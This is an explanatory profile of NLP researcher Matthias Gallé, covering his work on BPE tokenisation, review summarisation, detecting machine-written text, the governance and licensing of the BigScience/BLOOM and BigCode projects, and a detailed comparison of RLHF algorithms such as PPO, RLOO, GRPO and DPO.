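# Matthias Gallé on open language-model collaboration, BigScience and learning from human feedback

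## Who is Matthias Gallé, and what has he worked on?

Matthias Gallé is a computer scientist who works on natural-language processing. He spent more than a decade in corporate research laboratories and co-led BigScience, the open collaboration that built the BLOOM language model in 2022. Since then he has trained commercial models at the start-ups Cohere and Poolside. He has also co-written a paper on simpler ways to train models on human preferences, and work on how poorly AI serves most of the world's languages. Nearly all his papers have several authors, and on many he is not the first author.

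### Career

Gallé earned his first degree in computer science at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba in Argentina. According to The Org, a directory of company staff, he was then a doctoral student in bioinformatics at INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, from November 2007 to December 2010. Naver Labs Europe (2026), in the biography for a seminar he gave there, lists the doctorate as theoretical computer science and dates it to 2011. The thesis won an award from the French Association for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Rakuten Technology Conference (2017).

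He joined Xerox Research Centre Europe in January 2011 and became a manager in December 2014. NAVER, the South Korean internet company, bought the centre in 2017 and renamed it NAVER LABS Europe. Gallé stayed, first leading the language-processing team and eventually all the laboratory's research. In September 2022 he moved to Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, where he led post-training teams.

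By June 2026 he was doing the same job at Poolside, which builds models for programming. His seminar biography does not include the date of his move, but a June 2024 journal article still lists Cohere as his employer.

### A few terms

A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the start of a sentence, it returns a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, software picks one, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again. The network stores what it has learnt in its *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts little by little. Developers usually give a model's size as its parameter count.

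During *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of more than 30 trillion tokens, drawn from web pages, code and synthetic text, for Laguna, the family of models Gallé worked on most recently. A pre-trained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Post-training* is everything that comes afterwards and turns the raw model into a usable assistant or agent. Typically, the model first learns to imitate good example answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers, each answer is scored, and the model is trained to favour the better ones.

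A developer that releases *open weights* lets anyone download the parameters. It may still keep the training data and the code to itself.

### Why short token sequences help

Most developers cut text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, or BPE. The algorithm starts from single characters or bytes and finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often. It merges that pair into a new symbol and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In English text, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", which then merges with "e" to form "the". Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several.

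By 2019 researchers in machine translation used BPE by default, without a good account of why it worked. Gallé offered one in *Investigating the Effectiveness of BPE* (2019), one of the few papers he wrote alone. He placed BPE in a family of compression algorithms that shorten a file by giving repeated strings short names, and tested others from this family in its place across different datasets, language pairs, translation models and vocabulary sizes. For a fixed vocabulary size, the fewer tokens an algorithm needed to cover the test text, the better the translations scored on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

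On this account, BPE works because it compresses well. The evidence is a pattern across algorithms in translation alone, so it does not show whether shorter sequences also make a general-purpose model better. BPE has stayed in use longer than the translation systems of 2019, and Poolside used it in 2026 to build Laguna's vocabulary of 100,352 tokens.

### Summarising reviews without example summaries

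Gallé and his colleagues at NAVER looked for ways to train a summariser for product reviews without human-written example summaries, because paying people to write them is expensive.

In *Unsupervised Aspect-Based Multi-Document Abstractive Summarization* (2019), Coavoux, Elsahar and Gallé addressed a weakness in MeanSum, an earlier system for summarizing reviews. MeanSum turned each review into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the vectors and wrote a summary from the average. But averaging contradictory opinions, such as "great battery" and "terrible battery", doesn't produce a sensible one. Their system instead grouped sentences by the aspect they discussed, such as price or ease of use. Within each group, it kept the sentences whose tone a classifier judged most confidently, averaged only those, and generated one sentence per group.

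They tested the system on Amazon reviews of six types of product, using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100. It scored 38, against 16 for averaging everything. A generic clustering method that didn't use aspects scored 37, so nearly all the gain came from grouping the sentences rather than from using aspects. An older system that copied sentences from the reviews scored 43, but the reference summaries also consisted of copied sentences, which favoured it.

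Two years later the group dropped much of this machinery. Elsahar, Coavoux and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised and Controlled Multi-Document Opinion Summarization*, started from the idea that one real review can pass for a summary of other, similar reviews. That gives a training set for free. On Yelp, the business-review site, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Take one review of a business as the target, and find the eight other reviews of the same business that most resemble it in vocabulary.
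2. Keep only the best-matched sets for each business. This left about 340,000 training examples from 22,500 businesses.
3. Tag every review with *control tokens*: its rating, the type of business, and up to eight words from the review that are typical of that type, such as "wine" or "ingredients".
4. Train a standard neural network to write the target review from the eight others and the tags.
5. When summarising new reviews, where no target exists, collect the tags that recur most in the input and feed them to the network as the start of its output.

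The control tokens were there to reduce hallucination, meaning generated text with no basis in the input. They seem to have mattered a good deal, since the system scored 32.8 on ROUGE-1, a count of shared words, with them and 25.3 without them. MeanSum scored 28.6. When Elsahar and colleagues gave the network tags that did not occur in the reviews, it mostly ignored them, so it was not simply copying the tags.

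They also paid crowd workers to check the summaries against the original reviews. The workers judged 87% of the new system's summaries factually correct, compared with 73% for MeanSum and 96% for the reference summaries. The first two percentages are based on only 54 and 59 summaries, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. Results on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes were more mixed. The system matched the reference summaries better than the older methods tested, but two of those methods conveyed the sentiment of the reviews more accurately.

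As a side effect of learning from real reviews, the network wrote like a reviewer. One sample summary of a sandwich shop describes a first visit and what "my husband" ordered, although neither the visit nor the husband existed. Elsahar and his co-authors recommended that anyone using such a system include a clear disclaimer.

### Repetition against cohesion

An *extractive* summariser, which only copies sentences from its source, will not invent people the source doesn't mention. But the copied sentences often repeat each other and do not connect. Fixing one problem tends to worsen the other, because mentioning the same people and things makes sentences read as connected but also makes them repetitive.

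Gallé worked on this problem with Ronald Cardenas and Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh, and the work continued after he left NAVER. In *On the Trade-off between Redundancy and Cohesiveness in Extractive Summarization*, Cardenas, Gallé and Cohen (2024) studied long, highly repetitive documents, looking at systems that learn from a reward and systems that learn without supervision. The first version, *On the Trade-off between Redundancy and Local Coherence in Summarization* (2022), took its unsupervised method from a psychological theory of reading. The program breaks the text into propositions, small units of meaning, and simulates how a reader holds them in memory in order to favour content that connects with what came before without repeating it.

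A follow-up, *Keep it Together* (2024), handled the problem with two separate controls. One limits repetition while the program reads the source, and the other sets the balance between informativeness and cohesion when it picks sentences. In tests on news, scientific articles, patents and government reports, reducing repetition in what the program read also significantly reduced it in the summaries.

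### Spotting machine-written text

In 2021, people worried more about someone flooding a website with thousands of machine-written articles than about any single one. Most detectors examined one document at a time and were trained on labelled samples from the model they were meant to detect. Gallé, Rozen and colleagues (2021) thought it unrealistic to rely on such samples, since an adversary can retrain the model or change how it picks words. In *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, they posed the problem of finding the machine-written documents in a large collection suspected of containing many, without using any labelled machine text.

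A language model gives each token x a probability P(x | c) after context c. Sampling straight from P often produces incoherent text, so developers usually exclude the unlikely tokens. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens, and *nucleus sampling* keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p. In both methods, the software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum Z, so that they add up to 1, and samples from them.

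Text generated this way has nearly the same word frequencies as human text but differs in longer strings of words. Across a large collection, models reuse stock phrases such as "In the latter part of the" and "they had nothing to do with" more than people do. Neither phrase would look suspicious to a reader in a single document.

The detector first lists every string of at least 20 characters that occurs three times or more in the pile and is not part of a longer repeated string. It picks 20 of these at random, provisionally labels the documents that contain them "machine", and trains a small classifier to tell those documents from a comparison set. It repeats this with another 20 strings, up to 100 times. Each classifier votes on every document, and human moderators get a list with the most-voted documents at the top. Combining the votes is much more reliable than using a single round of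 labels, which contains many mistakes.

To test the detector, Gallé and colleagues took paragraphs from 100 popular books on Project Gutenberg. They gave the first two sentences of each to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and mixed its continuations with an equal number of the real ones, so a random guess would be right half the time. With the largest version they used (774 million parameters) and a small reserve of known human text for comparison, over 90% of the detector's top 5,000 documents were machine-written under top-k sampling, and over 80% under nucleus sampling. Flagging every document with a repeated phrase gave only 71% and 58%, so the voting added a lot. Results were clearly worse with no known human text, and the human passages ranked near the top in that setting included one from *Moby-Dick*.

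The even split between human and machine text makes the method look more effective than it is, as does its reliance on exact repeats, which an adversary could break up by rewording. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) describes DetectGPT, a later detector that makes small changes to a text and checks whether a reference model assigns the altered versions lower probability. It needs token probabilities, which companies do not always provide, and paraphrasing substantially weakens several detectors of this general kind.

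Gallé also contributed to a more theoretical debate about what language models learn about language. According to ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, he wrote *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) with five co-authors. The hypothesis is that a model cannot predict words well unless it has learned on its own the kind of structure that linguists describe, such as parts of speech.

Most of this research has been superseded, because a single large model can now summarise, translate or rewrite text on request, without a purpose-built system for each task. Gallé's work followed that change. One of his posts for Cohere announced a summarisation service that customers could call from their own software. In later papers, he turned to programming. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, with Gallé as the last author, argued in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) that popular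 coding tests had leaked into the training of the models they were meant to measure, and released 161 new Python problems as a cleaner test.

### The company models

According to his seminar biography, Gallé worked on Cohere's Command R and Command A families and on Poolside's Laguna M series. The biography does not mention the smaller Laguna XS.2, which Poolside started as soon as Laguna M.1 had finished pre-training and built with the same internal system. Both Laguna models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and so need less computation to run.

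XS.2 was Poolside's first open-weight model, and the weights of M.1 followed. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, unlike Cohere's licence for the weights of Command R and Command A. None of the four models came with its training data. Poolside's technical report describes how the company collected and mixed the data for Laguna, but Poolside lists no public datasets on its page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The company has since released the 118-billion-parameter Laguna S 2.1, which it announced in *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026).

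| Model | Date | Parameters | Licence for the weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | March 2024 | 35 billion | CC-BY-NC (non-commercial) | Not released |
| Command A | March 2025 | 111 billion | CC-BY-NC (non-commercial) | Not released |
| Laguna M.1 | Technical report May 2026 | 225.8 billion (23.4 billion used per token) | Apache 2.0 | Described, not released |
| Laguna XS.2 | Technical report May 2026 | 33.4 billion (3 billion used per token) | Apache 2.0 | Described, not released |

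## How was BigScience governed, and what did its organisers learn?

BigScience was an open research project in which more than a thousand people, most of them volunteers, set out to build a large language model. It ran for about a year and a half from January 2021. Its main products were ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in many languages, and BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on it. Gallé mainly helped organise the project. According to BigScience's list of working groups, he chaired the workshop-organisation group with Angela Fan and Suzana Ilić. The group worked out how to structure the collaboration and planned its live events, newsletters and forum.

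### Why build a model in the open?

When the project had a little over 500 members, Gallé and six other participants argued for it in an op-ed on VentureBeat, a technology news site. They wrote that technology giants held most of the resources needed to train the best language models, and that academics had little or no access to the results. Outsiders therefore could not check what a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 could do, where it failed or how biased it was. In BigScience's *Introduction*, a statement of their aims, the founders added that even researchers with access to GPT-3 lacked its training data and its checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Without the data, nobody can tell whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it.

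Gallé and his co-authors modelled BigScience on CERN, the European physics laboratory where thousands of scientists share machines that no single university could build. The comparison works well for the cost of training but less well for the organisation, because CERN is a treaty body with permanent staff and a budget from its member states, while BigScience had a grant of computing time and whatever hours people could spare.

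The argument for involving a thousand people depends more on data than on access, since one laboratory could train a model and publish everything. Most training sets consisted largely of English text that developers had taken from the web because it was easy to get. The op-ed's signatories wanted to choose sources deliberately so that the data would represent more languages, places and social groups.

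### How the groups made decisions

*BigScience*, a case study that Gallé co-wrote (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), traces the project to talks between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and the two public bodies behind Jean Zay, a French supercomputer with close to 2,700 graphics processors. The founders applied for 5 million hours of computer time on it in February 2021, according to BigScience's *Short history*. Once more than 200 people had joined, they decided to run the project as a year-long research workshop. The 10 working groups they first proposed grew to 30, on subjects from tokenisation to law and the carbon footprint of training.

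Anyone could propose a group, or offer to chair one, by adding an entry to a shared document. Existing chairs had a say in choosing new ones, and Gallé's organisation group voted when it had to choose. Wolf in particular could turn a candidate down or ask a chair to leave, and the organisers warned volunteers to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness". If a group fell idle, its chairs had to produce a bare minimum themselves. For the data groups, that could mean gathering text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

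Participants lived on almost every continent, so the organisers relied mainly on written communication. Members talked on Slack, commented on documents that the whole project could read, and settled many technical choices on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The chairs of all the groups held a call every two weeks, and the project ran six live events for everyone. Akiki and colleagues found that live meetings were better for nuanced discussion but hard to arrange across so many time zones.

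A decision at BigScience could go ahead once the group had addressed the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) calls this "consensus, rather than unanimity". People kept talking until they had dealt with every major objection, but they did not all have to agree. In a few cases they gave up on consensus and asked a core organiser to decide.

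### The ethical charter, from first ideas to adoption

The ethical charter went through this whole process. The organisers wanted a set of values that every member could commit to and that the groups could draw on when writing documents such as the licence.

It began as a shared document in which participants suggested values. People from several disciplines then met every two weeks for months and continued the discussion in writing between meetings. Akiki and colleagues recall that definitions of values provoked strong feelings. They also had trouble getting many people to take part until there was a first draft to react to.

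The drafters preferred the Confucian idea of harmony, in which conflicting values can coexist, to the main Western traditions, such as utilitarianism. In their view, those traditions work towards a single definition of what is valuable. Five of the charter's values are ends in themselves: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. The other values are means to these ends, and the project could replace them over time. Work across disciplines, for instance, was a means to inclusivity.

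Specialists in ethics and law made the final revision of BigScience's charter, and members adopted the latest version through a questionnaire. The questionnaire reached people who had no time for ethical debates but left less room to discuss individual points. Under the charter, members who did not share one of its values kept the right to object. Akiki and colleagues don't report how many members replied, so it is hard to tell how much of the membership the consensus covered.

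Agreeing on the five values was probably easier because nobody had to rank them. Members faced harder choices later, when applying the values meant weighing openness, which favoured giving BLOOM to everyone, against responsibility, which favoured limiting what people did with it.

### The licence

The organisers first discussed a non-commercial licence but dropped the idea for two reasons, according to Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) in a later part of *Social Context of LLMs*. The group could not define commercial use, and the risk of harm often depends more on what people do with a model than on whether they make money from it. Cohere, Gallé's next employer, later chose a non-commercial licence for its open weights.

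BigScience (2022) instead wrote its own Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Anyone may use, change and share BLOOM, except for 13 restricted uses. They may not use it, for example, to give medical advice, to predict for the police whether someone will commit a crime, or to publish text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who shares BLOOM or a modified version must bind the next user to the same restrictions.

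On *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a page where Jernite had invited comments, a researcher in linguistic steganography objected to the disclosure rule. Linguistic steganography hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and it depends on readers not knowing that a machine wrote the text. The researcher's point was that the rule would therefore also forbid a possible tool against censorship. A BigScience member promised to discuss this with others.

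The licence is also hard to enforce. It is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", a group that never became a legal entity, so it is unclear who would take a violator to court. Responsible-AI licences spread anyway, and about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023.

### Who took part, and what they thought of it

More than 1,200 people registered. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the project's released products for 365 of them, or about 30%. The case study's count of 38 countries is based on where 308 of these contributors lived, most often the United States. Other accounts give higher country counts, such as the more than 70 in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but these cover all of the thousand or so participants. The figure of 365 is better read as a minimum, because advice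 and organisational work leave few traces in a dataset or a model.

At the end, the organisers sent participants a survey and received 24 replies. Respondents rated communication within their own group highly and communication between groups much lower. Some had joined late and struggled to navigate the many channels, and some disliked the dominance of English. When asked what they would change, most wanted more steering, the chance to join earlier and more funding. Almost 70% said they would take part in a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out.

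Twenty-four replies are about 2% of those who registered, and almost 70% of 24 is about 16 people. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to just over 80%. This sample was not random, and people who had stopped participating were probably less likely to answer. The complaints are more informative than the praise because they come from people who mostly liked the project, but 24 replies are too few to show how common any complaint was.

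### Three trade-offs

Akiki and colleagues describe three trade-offs that they think the project could have handled better.

BigScience stayed an informal collaboration rather than becoming a legal entity, partly because founding an organisation would have taken too long. People who worked in industry could join without asking their managers for formal approval, but companies with powerful legal departments found it harder to take part. The project also could not pay contributors or cover non-computing expenses such as licensing fees.

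A few groups could have trained a multilingual model more quickly on a filtered version of OSCAR, an existing collection of web text, but this would have left out much of the legal, ethical and social work that motivated BigScience. The broader plan had many interdependent steps. Ideally, members would have agreed on rules for handling data, then found sources, then cleaned and analysed the text. But their slot on the Jean Zay supercomputer set a deadline for the text, so they did much of this work at the same time, "with more or less success".

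The organisers encouraged people to pursue research that was useful to them, even if it contributed nothing to BLOOM. Groups working on biomedical data and historical texts became separate projects. This flexibility made the collaboration fairer to its volunteers but much harder to plan. Two Hugging Face employees, one full-time and one part-time, managed the programme, and Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that later projects put significant resources into such roles early.

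### How far did consensus carry the project?

Hugging Face's contribution went beyond those two posts. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that when the bottom-up, consensus-based project struggled to make decisions and meet fixed deadlines, the company often solved the problem by committing its own resources. They think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without those resources. The admission is more credible because it conflicts with the picture of BigScience as a bottom-up project. Still, four of the seven co-authors, including Ilić, were or had been on Hugging Face's staff and had some reason to stress its role.

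The admission leaves unclear whether the company's staff finished late tasks for groups or overruled those groups, and Akiki and colleagues do not count how often either happened. Consensus seems to have worked for the charter, a question of principle that people could spend months on. When the supercomputer's schedule set the deadline, the project relied on a company with paid staff, whose chief science officer could also ask chairs to step down. BigScience is therefore good evidence that a large open group can agree on values and rules, but much weaker evidence that it can deliver a model without the support of a host.

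### BLOOM after its release

BLOOM trained on Jean Zay for 117 days, from March to July 2022. Estimates of the public computing time's value range from €3 million in the OECD's catalogue to US$7 million in Nature's *Open-Source Language AI Challenges Big Tech's Models* (2022). The finished model was slightly larger than GPT-3 and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

Hugging Face presented BLOOM in *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) as the first multilingual large language model trained in complete transparency. Journalists also contrasted it with the big companies' work. WHYY's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists' concerns*, for instance, described it as a would-be antidote to closed systems. France's minister of higher education, Sylvie Retailleau, was proud of the project but more guarded about the technology. She said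 in CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* that such models still needed much more research and a thorough assessment of their energy use before anyone scaled them up.

BigScience published much of what the op-ed had found missing elsewhere, including the model's architecture, a catalogue of its data and its training log. The training data was spread very unevenly across the model's 46 languages. English made up 30% of it. The Niger-Congo family, which accounts for 20 of the languages, made up 0.03%, according to model-card figures in Slator's *BLOOM AI Language Model*. That is about half a gigabyte out of 1,600.

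Jernite, Talat and colleagues found that most earlier work on measuring bias focused on English and was of limited use for a multilingual model. They cautioned that their own tests could reveal harmful biases but not show that a model had none.

BLOOM's size soon looked less important. In April 2023 Harm de Vries of the software company ServiceNow published an analysis suggesting that developers could go further in training smaller models on more text. By then he was co-leading BigCode, a follow-up to BigScience. BigCode's main model had less than a tenth of BLOOM's parameters.

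### What later projects kept and changed

BigCode set out in September 2022 to build open models that write computer code. Like BigScience, it had working groups, volunteers and a licence that restricted some uses. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) explains that it also wrote down much of what BigScience had left informal.

| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
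| Hosts | Hugging Face, with French public computing bodies | Hugging Face and ServiceNow |
| Legal basis | Informal collaboration | Research agreement between the two companies |
| When discussion fails | Participants may ask a core organiser to decide | A steering committee breaks the tie |
| Participants | Over 1,200 registered | 675 by May 2023 |
| Computing | Public supercomputer | The companies' own clusters |

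Several of these changes address problems from BigScience. ServiceNow's staff spent several months collecting code before the official launch, so the volunteers did not have to build the dataset under time pressure. The project then trained a small model, SantaCoder, before attempting the larger StarCoder. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the two companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees, and that volunteers gave at least as much time. In return for a smoother process, participants accepted a narrower project in which a committee led by the two companies set the research strategy.

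BigCode also gave people outside the project a say. Its tool "Am I in The Stack" let programmers check whether the training data, The Stack, included their code and ask for its removal. Only 44 people had opted out by the time the project prepared StarCoder's data. Many programmers may never have heard of the tool, so that number does not show that everyone else consented. Some who opted out said that BigCode should have asked permission first. Removal was also incomplete, since copies of the code could remain in other people's repositories. BigCode members conceded in the OECD's *BigCode* that some programmers who wanted to opt out could not while training was under way.

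Other offshoots of BigScience include BigLAM, which works with libraries, archives and museums, and a speech and text consortium that has European Commission funding. Cohere's Aya project also relied on volunteers around the world, but a single company hosted it. Like BLOOM, Poolside's Laguna models have open weights, but their licence doesn't restrict use and the company chose the training data itself.

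## Does learning from human feedback need a complicated algorithm?

BigScience's main product was a pre-trained model. At Cohere, Gallé's teams worked on post-training, where the usual method was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers mostly ran it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that takes a lot of computation and is hard to tune. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that a much simpler algorithm from 1992 works at least as well. Gallé was the third of eight authors, all of whom worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere For AI.

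### The three stages of RLHF

Nobody can write down a formula for "an answer people would like", so RLHF trains a second model to predict what people prefer.

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The language model learns to imitate good example answers.
2. *Reward modelling.* People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to give a score r(x, y) to any answer y to a prompt x. Its training minimises −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other.
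3. *Reinforcement learning.* The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A language model that pursues the score alone drifts into incoherent text. The third stage therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, which researchers call the *policy*, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, the penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the penalty is called the KL penalty.

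### Why PPO is expensive

PPO treats every token as a separate decision, but the reward model only scores finished answers. To evaluate individual tokens, PPO trains another network, the *critic*, which predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. A token's *advantage* is roughly how much more reward followed than the critic predicted, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely.

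PPO also limits how far the policy can move. It usually makes several updates on one batch of answers, and at each update it divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, often 0.8 to 1.2, a rule called *clipping* stops PPO from pushing the token's probability further in the same direction.

This requires up to four networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference copy, the reward model and the critic. Each can have billions of parameters. The critic and the policy also have to learn at the same time, and getting the settings right takes specialist experience.

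### The case for something simpler

Researchers designed PPO for programs that learn from scratch, such as one that begins a video game by pressing random buttons. Estimates of how to improve such a program vary wildly from one sample to the next, and one bad update can ruin it. Ahmadian and colleagues thought a language model was much less likely to be ruined this way, because pre-training and fine-tuning have already taught it to write sensible answers.

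Their measurements support this. After the first token of an answer, their fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They also varied λ, a PPO setting that controls how much training relies on the critic's predictions. Relying on them heavily gives steadier but biased estimates, and training reached higher rewards the less it relied on them. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average, and turning it off helped slightly, if anything.

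They also questioned treating each token as a separate action. The reward model scores only the whole answer, and adding a token changes the text in a completely predictable way, so they argued that the whole answer can be treated as one action with one reward.

The clipping figure partly reflects their set-up. They made only two updates on each batch of answers before generating new ones, so the policy had little time to move away from the version that generated them. This is nearly *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from its own latest output rather than from the output of an older version (*off-policy*).

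### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

The 1992 algorithm is REINFORCE. For each answer that the model samples, it changes the parameters in proportion to

(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The baseline b determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one. Without a baseline, if all rewards were positive, the algorithm would push up the probability of every answer, good or bad. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far, but this ignores that some prompts are harder than others.

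REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

(1/k) Σᵢ [R(x, yᵢ) − (1/(k−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ R(x, yⱼ)] ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

The part in square brackets is the advantage. The other answers do the critic's job, so RLOO needs three networks instead of four. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6:

| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Distance from the mean (3) | GRPO advantage |
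|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3 | 1.60 |

With four answers, each RLOO advantage is 4/3 of the reward's distance from the mean. In general, if k rewards have mean m, the rewards other than a given reward r add up to km − r, so their average is (km − r)/(k − 1). Subtracting that average from r gives the advantage, k/(k − 1) × (r − m). The factor k/(k − 1) is the same for every answer, so it only makes the updates slightly larger.

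Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), another method without a critic, keeps PPO's clipping and divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is about 1.87 here. Rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 would therefore produce the same GRPO advantages as the rewards in the table, while the RLOO advantages would be ten times smaller. As a result, GRPO gives a prompt whose answers receive similar rewards as much weight as one whose answers receive very different rewards.

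Ahmadian and colleagues also tested two methods that avoid reinforcement learning. RAFT samples several answers and fine-tunes the model on the best one only. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with the loss

−log σ(β log [π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)])

which falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the reference copy does.

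### The 2024 experiments

The experiments used two public datasets of human preferences. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH) contains conversations with an assistant. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on both, and Llama-7B on HH only. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with reference answers from the datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer.

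| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, two samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, one sample | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10, 15 and 32 points on the three tests. Some of that lead comes from the extra answers, which take time to generate, so REINFORCE with one sample is the closer comparison. It beat PPO by 3, 9 and 23 points. A simplified PPO without clipping, which still treated each token as a separate action, scored 70.4, 36.4 and 52.3, slightly below REINFORCE on every test. Treating the whole answer as one action therefore did not lower scores.

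The results for methods without reinforcement learning are less one-sided. DPO beat single-sample REINFORCE on both HH tests, and with Llama it came within about two points of the best RLOO result. RAFT with four samples was also close behind RLOO on HH, although it was less robust than RLOO when Ahmadian and colleagues added noise to the rewards. Differences of a few points deserve little weight, since RLOO with Pythia did better on HH with two samples than with four.

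### Did PPO get a fair trial?

The largest gap is the most doubtful. On HH, the PPO-trained Llama model wrote answers averaging 16.5 tokens, about a dozen words, compared with 60.6 tokens for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, and such short answers would often lose. PPO's result looks more like a training run that went wrong than PPO at its best.

The search for good settings was also narrow. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. They chose 10⁻⁶, the lowest rate they tried, for every method, so the extra option for RLOO made no difference. In a later and much larger comparison, the best rate for PPO on HH was 10⁻⁷. This suggests that a lower rate might have helped PPO in 2024, but does not prove it, because the models were different.

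Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they neither had people judge the answers nor checked for *over-optimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Both omissions affect all the methods, but the second matters especially for RLOO, because much of the case for it is that it raises the score more effectively.

### What later comparisons found

Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) confirmed RLOO's efficiency more clearly than its lead in quality. Hugging Face's version used 50–70% less graphics memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast. With Pythia-6.9B and two samples, it won 78.7% of the TL;DR comparisons, above the original figure, but Hugging Face's engineers described it only as "competitive" with PPO.

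They also found a drawback to treating an answer as one action. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model round numbers slightly differently. These small errors multiply over a whole answer, and in one ten-token example a ratio that should have been 1 was about 12. In their implementation, clipping such ratios removed 20–40% of each batch for RLOO, compared with about 3% for PPO.

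The larger comparison was a direct response to *Back to Basics*. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, called the 2024 search for settings "somewhat limited" and ran more than 3,500 training runs on the same two datasets. They measured how often each method's answers beat those of the model before reinforcement learning. With a 7-billion-parameter model as judge, the results were:

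| Method | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO lost again after a wider search, this time by about 10 points on HH. That gap is similar to the 2024 gap between REINFORCE and PPO with Pythia and less than half the gap with Llama. This strengthens the suspicion that the Llama result was an outlier. The evidence is limited, though, because Spangher and colleagues trained models of only 2 billion parameters, used 200 test prompts for each comparison and put the judge's accuracy at about 70%. They also did not test RLOO itself, and their DPO, unlike the 2024 version, collected new preferences during training.

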